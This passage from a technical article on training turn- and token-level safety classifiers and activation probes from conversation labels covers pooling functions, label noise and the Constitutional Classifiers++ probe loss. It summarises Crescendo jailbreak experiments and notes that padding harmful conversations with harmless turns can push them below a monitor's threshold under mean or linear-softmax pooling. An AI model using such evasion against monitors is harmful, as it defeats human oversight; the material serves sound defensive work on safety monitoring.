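Suppose 2% of the 9,000 harmless turns in harmful-labelled conversations are about storing household chemicals, compared with 0.1% of the 10,000 turns in harmless-labelled ones. The ratio of these rates is $g = 20$, and the counts are 180 turns and 10. A harmless question about where to keep bleach then scores $180/190$, or about 0.95, while a harmful turn with $r = 100$ on a topic equally common in both kinds of conversation scores 0.92. The classifier ranks the bleach question as more dangerous, and moving the cut can't fix that, because any cut that catches the harmful turn also flags the bleach question. The harmful turn would need an $r$ above 171 to score higher. Even a harmless topic only 3.1 times as common in harmful-labelled conversations as in harmless-labelled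 ones crosses the correct cut of 0.74.

This is consistent with Doran and Ray, even though some questions about bleach do occur in harmless-labelled conversations, because they assume that the text of an instance determines whether it is positive. Under that assumption, harmful text never occurs in a harmless-labelled conversation, so its ideal score is 1, which is above 0.95. Turns that are harmful only in context, like the question about which running club trains on Tuesdays, don't fit the assumption, so their scores can't reach 1. Even where the assumption holds, the gap between 0.95 and 1 is small. Doran and Ray's upper bound on the number of training examples grows with the fourth power of $1/\gamma$, and the topic imbalance reduces $\gamma$ from 10/19 to 1/19, which multiplies the bound by 10,000. The number of examples actually needed may be far lower, but the imbalance clearly increases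 it.

Topic is only one such shortcut. If a language model wrote the harmful conversations and real users wrote the harmless ones, every turn in the harmful conversations, even a greeting, has traces of the model's style. Data sources also differ in formatting, language and the assistant that produced the replies. The gap that Sheta and colleagues found between synthetic and real harmless chats suggests how much such differences can matter. Their detector wasn't trained on inherited labels, but a classifier that is can lower its training loss by learning these differences.

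In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four language models and trained simple classifiers to predict from the shape of a conversation whether the attack had succeeded. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991, but nearly all of this came from conversation length, because failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the inputs made no difference, because the classifiers then relied on the total distance between the embeddings of successive messages, which grows with every added turn.

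When the researchers cut all conversations to six turns, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Length may not explain the whole drop. Only 2,926 conversations were long enough to include, and 21.9% of those were successful attacks, compared with 69.6% of the full set. The remaining successes were the slow ones, which may have been harder to recognise. The labels also separated successful from failed attacks, not harmful from harmless conversations. Still, the researchers' advice to report results both with and without equal lengths applies to any data set with conversation labels.

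Long conversations contribute more turns, so if the harmful conversations had 20 turns each and the harmless ones 5, $p$ would be 0.8 and a neutral turn would score 0.8. Dividing each turn's weight in training by the number of turns in its conversation fixes this. Turn position would still help predict the label, because every turn after the fifth would come from a harmful-labelled conversation. A classifier can use position instead of harm if its input includes the position or if remarks like "as I said earlier" reveal it.

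The first condition fails almost by definition when the classifier also sees the preceding turns. In the running example's conversation with a harmful sixth turn, turns 7 to 10 are harmless, but their histories all include turn 6. No conversation labelled harmless has such a history, so the learned score stays near 1 to the end. The classifier has learned the running forecast $p_t$ of the conversation's label. The inherited labels are correct for that target, but they are wrong on turns 7 to 10 for a reviewer looking for the harmful turn, and more data won't fix this.

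A team can test the first condition directly. An annotator reads 30 harmful-labelled conversations that the classifier wasn't trained on and marks the harmless turns, about 270 in the running example. If the condition holds, these turns should get the same range of scores as turns from unseen harmless-labelled conversations, and the AUC between the two groups should be 0.5. With 270 turns, an AUC above about 0.54 would be hard to explain by chance, though the threshold would be a little higher if turns from the same conversation get similar scores. Reading the highest-scoring harmless turns usually reveals which shortcut is responsible.

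### Estimating the witness rate and correcting the scores

When the first condition holds, the remaining problem is that the scores are too high, and a team that knows the witness rate can correct them. Let $q$ be the share of harmless turns that sit in harmful-labelled conversations:

$$q = \frac{p(1-w)}{1-pw}.$$

In the running example this is 9/19. Every harmful turn has a harmful inherited label, and so does a share $q$ of the harmless ones. The learned score is therefore $s = \eta + q(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the true probability that the turn is harmful. Solving for it gives

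$$\eta = \frac{s-q}{1-q}.$$

A score of 0.74 becomes 0.5, as it should. Setting $\eta$ to 0.5 gives the general cut, $(1+q)/2$, which agrees with a formula for noisy labels that Menon and colleagues credit to Natarajan and colleagues (2013).

Alternatively, the team can build the correction into training by changing the loss. Write $\ell_1$ for the loss a turn would incur if its true label were harmful and $\ell_0$ for the loss if it were harmless. Turns marked harmful keep the loss $\ell_1$, while turns marked harmless get

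$$\frac{\ell_0 - q\,\ell_1}{1-q} = 1.9\,\ell_0 - 0.9\,\ell_1.$$

This works on average. Of every 19 harmless turns with the same text, 9 are marked harmful and contribute $9\ell_1$ to the loss. The other 10 contribute $19\ell_0 - 9\ell_1$, so the total is $19\ell_0$, the same as with correct labels. With cross-entropy, however, subtracting $\ell_1$ makes the loss on a turn marked harmless fall without limit as its score approaches zero. A large model that memorises its training turns can therefore drive the total loss down without learning anything useful. Correcting the scores after ordinary training avoids this.

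The same correction follows from positive-unlabelled learning, which deals with data in which one class has some reliable examples and everything else is an unlabelled mixture. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys its methods. Here the positive class is harmless turns. Its reliable examples are the turns of harmless-labelled conversations, and the mixture is the turns of harmful-labelled ones. Most methods assume that the reliable examples are a uniform random sample of their class, which is the same as the first condition. Under that assumption, the probability that a turn is harmless is $(1-s)$ divided by the share of harmless turns that come from harmless-labelled conversations, which is 10/19 in the running example.

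This view adds a way to correct for known biases. Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption under which the chance of being a reliable example depends on the example's features. A team that knows this chance for each topic can divide the predicted probability of a harmless label by it. Of the 190 harmless turns about household chemicals, 10 come from harmless-labelled conversations, so the divisor is 10/190. A score of 0.947 means the probability of a harmless label is 0.053, and dividing that by 10/190 gives a probability of 1 that the turn is harmless. To find the divisor, however, someone has to read the topic's turns in harmful-labelled conversations and count the harmless ones.

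All these corrections require the witness rate, which is easiest to estimate by counting harmful turns in a sample. Finding 50 harmful turns in fifty ten-turn conversations would put the rate roughly between 0.07 and 0.13. Over this range, the correct cut moves only from 0.741 to 0.733, and the evidence needed to flag a turn, $r$, falls from 19.6 to 18.4. Menon and colleagues likewise observe that noisy estimates may be enough for choosing a threshold. The uncertainty affects low probabilities more. A turn with a true probability of 0.05 would get an estimate anywhere between 0.035 and 0.065.

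One can also estimate the witness rate without reading anything. If some turns are certainly harmless, the lowest learned score equals $q$. With $p = 0.5$, the witness rate is then $1 - q/(1-q)$, so a lowest score of 0.474 implies a witness rate of 0.1. At low witness rates, small errors in the lowest score change the estimate a lot. A score of 0.454 would imply 0.17, and 0.494 would imply 0.02. Because a few outliers can distort the minimum, Menon and colleagues suggest using the 1% quantile instead and computing it on fresh data. They also warn that the model must be flexible. A linear logistic model can produce scores close to 0 or 1 however noisy the labels are, so this method is a poor choice for the linear activation probes that safety teams often use.

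More elaborate estimators calculate what share of the mixture could consist of reliable examples. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the popular ones all find the largest such share. If some harmful turns are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, like the question about the Tuesday club, these estimators count them as harmless. When 40% of harmful turns are like this, a true witness rate of 0.1 is estimated as 0.06. The paper proposes regrouping some of the data before estimating, which reduces the error in the share from 0.2 to 0.01 in its illustration.

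Shortcuts instead raise the estimated witness rate. If every harmful-labelled conversation has a recognisable style, none of the turns in those conversations look like the harmless-labelled turns, and the estimate approaches 1. An estimate far above the rate a reader finds in a handful of conversations is therefore a warning that the first condition has failed.

### Matched harmless conversations

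Better harmless data usually fix shortcuts more reliably than a correction formula, because they bring $g$ closer to 1 before training starts. For the household chemicals, replacing 19 of the 1,000 harmless conversations with 19 entirely about storing such products would be enough. The harmless-labelled class would then contain 200 turns on the topic, and the score of a harmless turn on it would fall from 0.95 to 0.47, which is also the score of any other plainly harmless turn.

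The team has to match the harmful and harmless conversations on every feature that could reveal the label, including source, language, length and assistant model. Mishra and colleagues' paired conversations are matched on topic and length. If role-play openings are common among attacks, the harmless class needs role-play that stays harmless. If the assistant's refusals reveal the label, the harmless class needs conversations in which the assistant mistakenly refused a reasonable request.

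One convenient source of conversations to label harmless is those that an automated filter flagged and a reviewer then cleared, since they tend to resemble the harmful ones in subject and wording. But reviewers make mistakes, probably more often in borderline conversations, and a cleared conversation may also contain a harmful turn that fell short of the threshold for action. Both raise $w_0$, the share of harmful turns among those marked harmless. The ranking still holds as long as $w$ is greater than $w_0$, but a witness rate of 0.1 leaves little margin, so it is worth rereading a sample of the cleared conversations before using them.

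Matching only works against shortcuts that someone has thought of. It also can't supply harmless examples of a feature that occurs only alongside harm, such as a user thanking the assistant for instructions that no harmless conversation would contain.

### How inherited labels compare with methods designed for bags

For years, researchers on multiple-instance learning tended to dismiss inherited labels because of the poor results in Dietterich and colleagues' musk experiments. Ray and Craven (2005), in *Supervised Versus Multiple Instance Learning*, tested this more broadly by comparing ordinary learning algorithms with versions adapted to bags. Some adapted versions were consistently better than their ordinary counterparts, but in several domains an ordinary algorithm beat every adapted one. They also found that penalising false positives more heavily could improve the ordinary algorithms.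 The formula for the learned score suggests that this helps because it has the same effect as raising the cut. In the running example, weighting errors on turns marked harmless 2.8 times as heavily is equivalent to moving the cut from 0.5 to 0.74.

Doran and Ray argue that the choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Early studies used accuracy, which depends on the classification threshold, while Ray and Craven used AUC, which depends only on the ranking. Doran and Ray's own experiments are more useful here because they scored individual instances. On 45 data sets of images, text and birdsong that had instance labels, they compared a standard support vector machine trained on inherited labels with four variants designed for bags. The standard machine had the best average rank for AUC on instances.

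Inherited labels failed badly on some data sets, which the average doesn't show. Twenty of the data sets consist of newsgroup text, the closest of the three kinds of data to conversations. Inherited labels gave the highest AUC on 10 of them and came within 0.003 of the best on two more. On the other eight, their AUC was between 0.08 and 0.49 below the best. In the worst case it was 0.454, slightly worse than guessing, while a method designed for bags reached 0.940 on the same data. The published results don't explain why the data sets differ, so a team can't use them to predict how well inherited labels will work on its own data.

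Doran and Ray recommend inherited labels as a baseline for any new method, which seems right for safety classifiers too. The baseline is quick to train, and a more complicated method isn't worth using if it can't beat the baseline on hand-labelled turns. But the newsgroup results are a good reason to try other methods, particularly when the witness rate is low and the classifier trains on many harmless turns labelled harmful.

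## Training turn scores through a pooling function

Training through a pooling function uses no labels for single turns, so it avoids the 9,000 wrong labels that turns inherit from their conversations in the running example. The pooling function determines which turn scores training raises and which it lowers, so it has to match how harmful turns make a conversation harmful.

### From a conversation label to a gradient

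Training repeats these steps for each conversation:

1. The classifier gives each turn $t$ a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, usually by computing a number $z_t$ and passing it through the logistic function.
2. The pooling function combines the scores into a conversation score $P$.
3. The cross-entropy loss compares $P$ with the conversation label $y$: $L = -y \log P - (1-y)\log(1-P)$.
4. The chain rule carries the error back to each turn:

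$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \begin{cases} -1/P & \text{if } y = 1 \\ 1/(1-P) & \text{if } y = 0 \end{cases}$$

5. The optimiser uses these gradients to adjust the classifier's weights slightly.

During training, $\partial L/\partial P$ is the same for every turn in a conversation, so $\partial P/\partial s_t$ alone determines each turn's share of the correction. A team that only wants turn scores can discard the pooling function after training.

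| Pooling function | Conversation score $P$ | $\partial P/\partial s_t$ | Assumption about harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 1 for the highest-scoring turn, 0 for the others | At least one turn is harmful |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | $1/T$ | All turns are harmful |
| Noisy-OR | $1-\prod_t (1-s_t)$ | $\prod_{j\neq t}(1-s_j)$ | At least one turn is harmful, and turns are independent |
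| Linear softmax | $\sum_t s_t^2 \big/ \sum_t s_t$ | $(2s_t-P)\big/\sum_j s_j$ | At least one turn is harmful |
| Top-$k$ | mean of the $k$ highest scores | $1/k$ for those turns, 0 for the others | At least $k$ turns are harmful |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, where the weights $a_t$ add up to 1 | $a_t$ | None fixed in advance, because the model learns the weights |

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) derives the gradients for maximum, mean, linear softmax and attention pooling.

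The loss on correct turn scores shows what each pooling function assumes. In the ten-turn conversation whose only harmful turn is the sixth, the correct scores are 1 for that turn and 0 for the others. The maximum, noisy-OR and linear softmax all return 1, so the loss is zero, but the mean returns 0.1, which gives a loss of 2.3. Training can reduce that loss only by raising the scores of the harmless turns, and the loss reaches zero when all ten turns score 1. For this conversation, mean pooling therefore has the same ideal solution as inherited labels.

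Top-$k$ pooling only partly fits the harassment policy that applies from the third insult. With $k = 3$, three perfectly scored insults correctly give a conversation score of 1, but two give 0.67. Because the conversation with two insults is labeled harmless, training lowers the scores of two real insults. Using the third-highest score alone gives 0 for two insults and 1 for three, which matches the policy exactly, but only one turn per conversation then receives a gradient.

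### One conversation under each rule

Suppose a conversation labelled harmful has five turns. The user writes turns 1, 3 and 5, and the assistant writes turns 2 and 4. Partway through training, the classifier scores the turns 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05. Noisy-OR gives the conversation a score of $1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.81$. Linear softmax divides the sum of the squared scores, 0.545, by the sum of the scores, 1.10, which gives 0.50.

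The turn columns below show the negative gradient of the loss. Training raises a turn's score where the number is positive and lowers it where the number is negative.

| Pooling function | Conversation score | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | +1.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.22 | +0.91 | +0.91 | +0.91 | +0.91 | +0.91 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.81 | +0.25 | +0.27 | +0.81 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
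| Linear softmax | 0.50 | −0.73 | −0.54 | +1.66 | −0.18 | −0.73 |
| Top-2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | +1.11 | +1.11 | 0 |

If turn 3 is the only harmful turn, linear softmax does what the team wants. But turn 3 might be a harmful request and turn 4 the assistant's compliant answer. In that case, the maximum gives the answer no training signal, and linear softmax lowers its score. Linear softmax raises turns that score above 0.25, half the conversation score, and lowers the rest. The answer scored 0.20, but at 0.30 its score would have been raised. Linear softmax thus tends to exaggerate the classifier's existing ranking. The answer's score may still recover, because the same classifier scores every conversation, and similar answers elsewhere may score high enough for training on them to raise this one too.

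Mean pooling pushes all five scores up equally, including those of turns that may be greetings. The push on the classifier's raw outputs $z_t$ is less even, at 0.19 for the third turn and 0.04 for the first, because the logistic function multiplies each gradient by $s_t(1-s_t)$. Inherited labels, with the loss averaged over the five turns, push the third turn by 0.06 and the first by 0.19, so they push hardest on the turns that look least harmful. Mean pooling pushes those turns less, even though both methods have the same ideal solution.

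The rules also differ on harmless-labelled conversations. The noisy-OR loss becomes $-\log(1-P) = -\sum_t \log(1-s_t)$, which is the ordinary loss with every turn labelled harmless. Those labels are all correct under the standard MIL assumption, but max pooling trains on only the highest-scoring turn. A simple improvement is to train on every turn of the harmless conversations with the ordinary loss and apply the pooling function only to the harmful conversations.

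On harmless conversations, linear softmax lowers high turn scores but also raises low ones, moving both towards half the conversation score. Wang and colleagues point out that all the turn scores still converge to zero with enough training, because the conversation score is a weighted average of them.

### How well the rules find the right part

The clearest comparison of pooling functions uses sound recordings. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 50,030 ten-second recordings, with labels that listed the vehicle and warning sounds in each recording but not when they occurred. They then tested the networks on 488 recordings in which the start and end times of the sounds were known. The table gives percentages for four of their five pooling functions.

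| Pooling function | F1, whole recordings | Precision, one-second segments | Recall, one-second segments | F1, one-second segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 |

As expected from the gradients, the maximum misses most of the segments that contain a sound, while the mean flags many that don't. The last three functions have nearly the same F1 for whole recordings, so a team that chose by this score would probably pick the mean. With two million training recordings, the mean even had the highest segment F1, at 46.8 against 45.4 for linear softmax. However, its missed, extra and confused segments together came to 101.8% of the number of true segments, compared with 78.9% for linear softmax.

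These results probably make the maximum look worse than it would on conversations. The published counts imply that a sound lasted about seven of the ten seconds in a recording where it occurred, or a witness rate of about 0.7. When only one turn in ten is harmful, there are no other harmful turns for the maximum to miss, and training through the mean also raises the scores of the nine harmless turns.

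Wang, Li and Metze (2018) found a more basic problem with noisy-OR in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*. They trained speech recognisers using labels that listed only which speech sounds occurred in each utterance. The error rate was 40.7% with the maximum and 91.5% with noisy-OR. In one utterance of 130 frames, a sound that was present scored only about 0.02 in every frame, but noisy-OR combines those scores into an utterance score of $1 - 0.98^{130}$, or about 0.93. The loss was already small, so further training would do little to raise any frame's score.

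Noisy-OR can also penalize one mistake several times, because a false alarm usually covers several similar neighbouring frames and noisy-OR counts each as independent evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the multiplication limits noisy-OR to small bags. A ten-turn conversation is a much smaller bag than 130 frames, but ten scores of 0.2 still combine to 0.89. A team using noisy-OR could therefore have a classifier that works well on conversations but never scores any turn above 0.2.

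The closest test on text is an older study of content moderation. In *Multiple Instance Learning for Offensive Language Detection*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2022) built two data sets to test whether group labels, such as those from bans and user reports, could train a classifier for single sentences. Each group in OLID-bags has two to eight hand-labelled tweets with similar vocabulary, and the witness rate is 40.5%. Each group in MINOR is a tweet with its replies, and the witness rate is 53.7%. Every method used BERT, an early and fairly small language model, and the figures are averages over five runs. Each cell gives the F1 for groups, then for single tweets.

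| Training method | OLID-bags | MINOR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of tweet scores | 0.755 / 0.775 | 0.917 / 0.820 |
| Mean of tweet scores | 0.666 / 0.643 | 0.899 / 0.806 |
| Attention over tweet scores | 0.758 / 0.784 | 0.924 / 0.826 |
| Attention over tweet embeddings | 0.768 / 0.772 | 0.928 / 0.817 |
| All tweets joined into one text | 0.746 / 0.776 | 0.912 / 0.817 |
| Mutual attention | 0.779 / 0.792 | 0.941 / 0.832 |
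| Labels for single tweets | 0.770 / 0.801 | 0.944 / 0.845 |

The paper's own method, mutual attention, computes each tweet's weight and score from the same number $z_t$, so a higher-scoring tweet always has more weight. On the five-turn conversation, this weighting would give the third turn 83% of the weight and the conversation a score of 0.61. Some activation probes are trained with a softmax-weighted loss based on a similar idea. Mutual attention also moves each tweet's score towards the group's score. Together, these changes reduced the share of groups with contradictory predictions to 3.0%, compared with 7.9% for an earlier attention method.

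Training on group labels alone came within 0.013 F1 of training on labels for single tweets. Apart from mean pooling on OLID-bags, the choice of method made little difference. Even a classifier trained on joined texts and then used to score tweets one at a time did about as well as maximum pooling.

These conditions were favourable, though. The witness rates were four to five times that of the running example, and the researchers derived each group label from its tweets' labels, so the standard MIL assumption held by construction. It may not hold for real bans. The tweet labels used to build MINOR's training set also came from a BERT classifier, although people labelled the 1,501 test tweets. On the test tweets, the classifier mislabelled 19.2% of single tweets but only 12.1% of groups. A group label can be right even when some of its tweet labels are wrong, which is somewhat encouraging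 for a team with noisy conversation labels.

In *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, Angelidis and Lapata (2017) trained a network called MILNET on reviews. It predicts the sentiment of each sentence, then uses attention weights to combine these predictions into a prediction of the reviewer's rating. On hand-labelled sentences, MILNET reached an F1 of 61.4 for Yelp reviews and 60.0 for film reviews. Replacing the attention weights with a plain average lowered these scores to 51.8 and 45.7.

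A classifier trained directly on sentence labels scored 56.2 and 58.3, but it had only about a thousand labelled sentences per collection, whereas MILNET could learn from hundreds of thousands of reviews. MILNET needed only a few thousand reviews to outperform it on sentences. Enough conversation labels can therefore be more useful than a small number of turn labels. This comparison favours MILNET more than a safety task would, because bad reviews tend to contain many negative sentences, while a harmful conversation may contain only one harmful turn.

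### Guessing turn labels and retraining

Another family of methods replaces the pooling function with explicit guesses at each turn's label. The classifier first trains on labels that the turns inherit from their conversations. It then scores the turns in harmful-labelled conversations, and these scores determine the turns' new labels, with at least one turn in each conversation kept harmful. Training and relabelling repeat until the labels stop changing. Turns in harmless-labelled conversations stay labelled harmless throughout.

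With a threshold of 0.5, relabelling would leave only the third turn of the five-turn conversation labelled harmful. This is better than labelling all five turns harmful if the third really is the only harmful one. But if the fourth is also harmful, the next round will train the classifier to label it harmless.

Raff and Holt describe two classic versions that use support vector machines. One, mi-SVM, infers a label for every instance, while the other, MI-SVM, represents each positive bag by its highest-scoring instance. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a shorter procedure that relabels only once. It trains a classifier on bags, relabels the instances in positive bags, and then trains an ordinary classifier on single instances.

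All these methods can turn an early mistake into a training label. Suppose again that every harmful conversation in the running example opens with the same harmless role-play set-up, which never occurs in the harmless conversations. After training on inherited labels, the opening scores about 1, while a harmful turn whose text is 100 times as common among harmful turns as among harmless ones scores 0.92. If the method labels only the highest-scoring turn of each harmful conversation as harmful, it labels 1,000 harmless openings harmful and all 1,000 harmful turns harmless. The next classifier learns these labels very well, so relabelling changes nothing and the procedure stops with turn labels that are consistent with every conversation label.

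Relabelling by threshold is safer here, because the role-play openings and the harmful turns both score above the correct threshold of 0.74 and keep their harmful labels. The classifier still flags the openings, but it doesn't lose the harmful turns. A team can also wait a few rounds before relabelling uncertain turns, or start from several different classifiers and look for turns they disagree on. None of this helps when all the classifiers learn the same shortcut. Adding a few harmless conversations with role-play openings to the training data would help much more.

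Maximum pooling has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. At each step, the gradient passes only through the highest-scoring turn, so if the opening turn scores highest early in training, later steps raise its score further.

### Training on a known share of harmful turns

If a team knows what share of each conversation is harmful, it can train on that share directly. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014), in *On Learning from Label Proportions*, analyse methods that choose a classifier whose predicted share in each bag matches the known one. For conversations, with $\pi_c$ as the known share in conversation $c$, the objective is to minimise

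$$\sum_c \ell\!\left(\frac{1}{T_c}\sum_{t=1}^{T_c} s_t,\; \pi_c\right),$$

where $T_c$ is the number of turns and $\ell$ measures the difference between the predicted and the known share. Harmless conversations have $\pi_c = 0$.

This is mean pooling with a realistic target. If one of the five turns in the example is harmful, the target is 0.20. The current mean is 0.22, so training lowers all five scores very slightly, whereas a target of 1 raised them all.

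A predicted share that matches the true one doesn't identify the harmful turn, because five scores of 0.20 would match just as well. The classifier has to learn which turn is harmful by comparing conversations, and that may not be enough. Yu and colleagues consider a bag in which at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the instances have the same label. If the classifier's predicted share is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, it labels at least a fraction $1 - 2\eta - \epsilon$ of the instances correctly. For a harmful conversation in the running example, $\eta$ is 0.1, so even a perfect match guarantees only 80% accuracy on turns, less than the 90% a classifier would get by flagging nothing.

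The proof also shows that this bound can't be improved without further assumptions. The role-play shortcut is an example of the worst case. The classifier flags the correct number of turns, one in ten, but it flags the wrong turn and misses the right one, so it makes two errors per conversation. When every bag is half positive, a classifier can match the share of positives in every bag and still get every instance wrong.

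More data only partly solves the problem. Yu and colleagues show that the number of bags their guarantee requires grows at most logarithmically with bag size. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1 in the share of harmful turns, going from 10 to 100 turns raises the main term by about a third. But one harmful turn changes that share by 0.1 in a 10-turn conversation and by only 0.01 in a 100-turn one. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 multiplies the number of bags required by more than 100.

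Most teams know only an average witness rate, which won't fit every conversation. They can instead apply the target to a large batch of harmful conversations, so that the average score over all turns in the batch has to be near 0.1. This works best when added to maximum or linear softmax pooling. The batch target limits how many turns the classifier flags, and the pooling function ensures that it flags at least one in each harmful conversation.

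### Why an attention weight is not a harm score

Attention pooling is popular partly because it seems to explain its own decisions. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, developed the standard version. The network turns each instance into an embedding $h_t$, a list of numbers that represents it, and calculates a weight from that embedding:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp\{u^\top \tanh(V h_t)\}}{\sum_j \exp\{u^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}, \qquad h = \sum_t a_t h_t.$$

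Training sets the parameters $u$ and $V$. A classifier predicts the bag label from the combined embedding $h$, so each turn gets a weight but no score of its own. Ilse and colleagues call attention a proxy for the scores that an instance classifier would give.

The weights in every conversation add up to 1. In a harmless five-turn conversation, at least one turn must therefore have a weight of 0.2 or more. In a conversation of ten equally harmful turns, each turn may have a weight of only 0.1. A threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 would then flag the harmless turn and miss all ten harmful ones.

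A weight also measures how much a turn influences the prediction, but not in which direction. The classifier might give a refusal a large weight because it is strong evidence that the conversation is harmless. MILNET avoids this confusion by computing a prediction for each sentence and a separate weight for its importance. Multiplying them raised the F1 on sentences to 63.4 for Yelp reviews and 64.0 for film reviews. The weight helped recognise neutral sentences, but telling praise from complaint still required the prediction.

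Even where attention combines real turn scores, the weights can mask errors in those scores. Wang and colleagues show that training on a harmless conversation shifts weight towards the turns with the lowest scores. Suppose the five-turn conversation had been harmless and training had produced weights of 0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.45. The conversation score would be 0.07, which is close to correct, but the third turn would still have a score of 0.70 and would receive only a tiny gradient because its weight is 0.02. In their sound recordings, this produced false alarms in stretches that training had given little weight.

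Attention weights do well on simple tests. *milearn* (2025), which presents a software package, reports 99% accuracy at finding the key digit in groups of handwritten digits. Results on real data are much less consistent. *SGPMIL* (2025) compares eight models on two collections of pathology slides with labels for small patches. The standard attention model had a patch-level AUC of 0.910 on one collection and only 0.560 on the other. The paper's own probabilistic model did better on both, with AUCs of 0.979 and 0.899.

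*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) compared trained models' attention weights with a baseline that ignores the image and puts the most weight on the middle slice of each brain scan, with less towards the ends. The attention weights were no better than the baseline at finding the slices with bleeding. An equivalent baseline for conversations would be a rule that always points to the last user message. A team should test that rule before trusting an attention model to locate harm.

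Researchers are still looking for ways to make the weights more reliable. *CAR-MIL* (2026) proposes counterfactual regularisation, while *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) mentions an earlier method that penalises weights concentrated on too few instances. That penalty seems poorly suited to conversations with a single harmful turn, where the weight should be concentrated on that turn.

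A team that already has an attention model can get an actual score for a turn by submitting that turn as a complete conversation. The turn's weight is then 1, so the classifier's output depends only on that turn. Liu and colleagues evaluated some of their embedding models this way. The scores can be unreliable if the training data included no conversations this short, and they can't capture harm that depends on context.

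### Testing whether a trained model keeps the assumption

A model that learns the role-play shortcut is at least using the presence of something as a sign of harm. Raff and Holt designed their test to catch models that rely on an absence. In the training data, every negative bag contained an easily recognisable marker that no positive bag had. In the test data, the marker appeared in the positive bags instead.

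Four neural networks, including the attention model from Ilse and colleagues, had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test, so they had learned only that a missing marker meant a positive bag. The paper also counts a fifth network as a failure, but its AUC in training was 0.495, so it had learned almost nothing that the test could expose. The network with maximum pooling scored 1.000 in the test. A support vector machine trained on inherited labels scored 0.998, although it ignores the standard assumption. Raff and Holt therefore warn that passing the test doesn't prove a model correct.

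Maximum pooling passes only the tests that fit its assumption. In another test, a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of instance, and maximum pooling had an AUC of 0.000. The attention model had an AUC of 1.000 on that test. On a third test, which also required both kinds but changed how often each appeared, its AUC was 0.477.

A safety team can run a similar test on its own classifier by adding small talk to the end of harmful conversations. With five extra turns that each score 0.05, the five-turn example keeps its score of 0.70 under the maximum and 0.45 under top-2 pooling. Noisy-OR rises from 0.81 to 0.85. Linear softmax falls from 0.50 to 0.41, and the mean falls from 0.22 to 0.135, so under either of these an attacker could get a harmful conversation below a threshold by adding harmless turns. Such padding doesn't lower the maximum, but false alarms become more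 likely under the maximum as conversations get longer.

The test doesn't show whether the right turn has the high score, especially if the classifier also reads the earlier turns. In the ten-turn conversation whose sixth turn is harmful, the classifier has the whole conversation as input when it scores turn 10. It can give that turn 0.95 and every other turn 0.05, and maximum pooling will give the conversation a score of 0.95, which nearly matches its label. Training on that label therefore wouldn't move the high score from turn 10 back to turn 6. Carbonneau and colleagues note that, under the standard assumption, one detected witness is enough to label a bag correctly, so errors on its other instances don't change the bag's predicted label.

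## Training activation probes that score a conversation as it unfolds

An activation probe can produce a new score at each token the model writes, because a language model's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token. This makes it suitable for a monitor that has to stop an answer partway through. Training the probe is harder, because the label covers the whole conversation, most of which may be harmless.

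### Harmful and harmless exchanges with the same opening

Suppose two users ask the same question about phone-tracking apps, and both answers open with the same paragraph on how such apps locate a phone. One answer then explains how to recover a lost phone, while the other explains how to hide the app on someone else's phone. The opening paragraph is harmless in both, but the second exchange is labeled harmful.

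The simplest way to train a probe on these exchanges is to apply the exchange's label at every token, with cross-entropy loss. Each token of the shared opening then gets one harmful label and one harmless label. If the probe gives the token a probability $p$ of being harmful, the two losses add up to $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The probe therefore ends up scoring plainly harmless text at about 0.5, which Cunningham and colleagues identify as a central difficulty for classifiers that score text during generation.

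This is the same problem that arises when turns inherit labels, but here it affects tokens. The score at each token approaches the share of training exchanges with the same opening that are labelled harmful. If nine in ten exchanges with an opening are labelled harmful, the score approaches 0.9. A threshold above 0.5 would prevent false alarms on the phone-tracking paragraph, but not on harmless exchanges with an opening like this.

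### How Anthropic's probe handles the opening

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* changes the loss so that the probe can score the opening as harmless even when the exchange has a harmful label. Training works as follows:

1. At each token $t$, the probe multiplies the activations from all the model's layers by learned weights and adds a constant. The result is a logit $z_t$, where zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and higher values mean that harm is more likely.
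2. It averages the latest 16 logits: $\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$.
3. It computes the cross-entropy loss $\ell_t$ between the probability at each position and the label of the exchange.
4. It adds up these losses, with more weight on the positions that have higher averaged logits:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\bar z_j/\tau)}.$$

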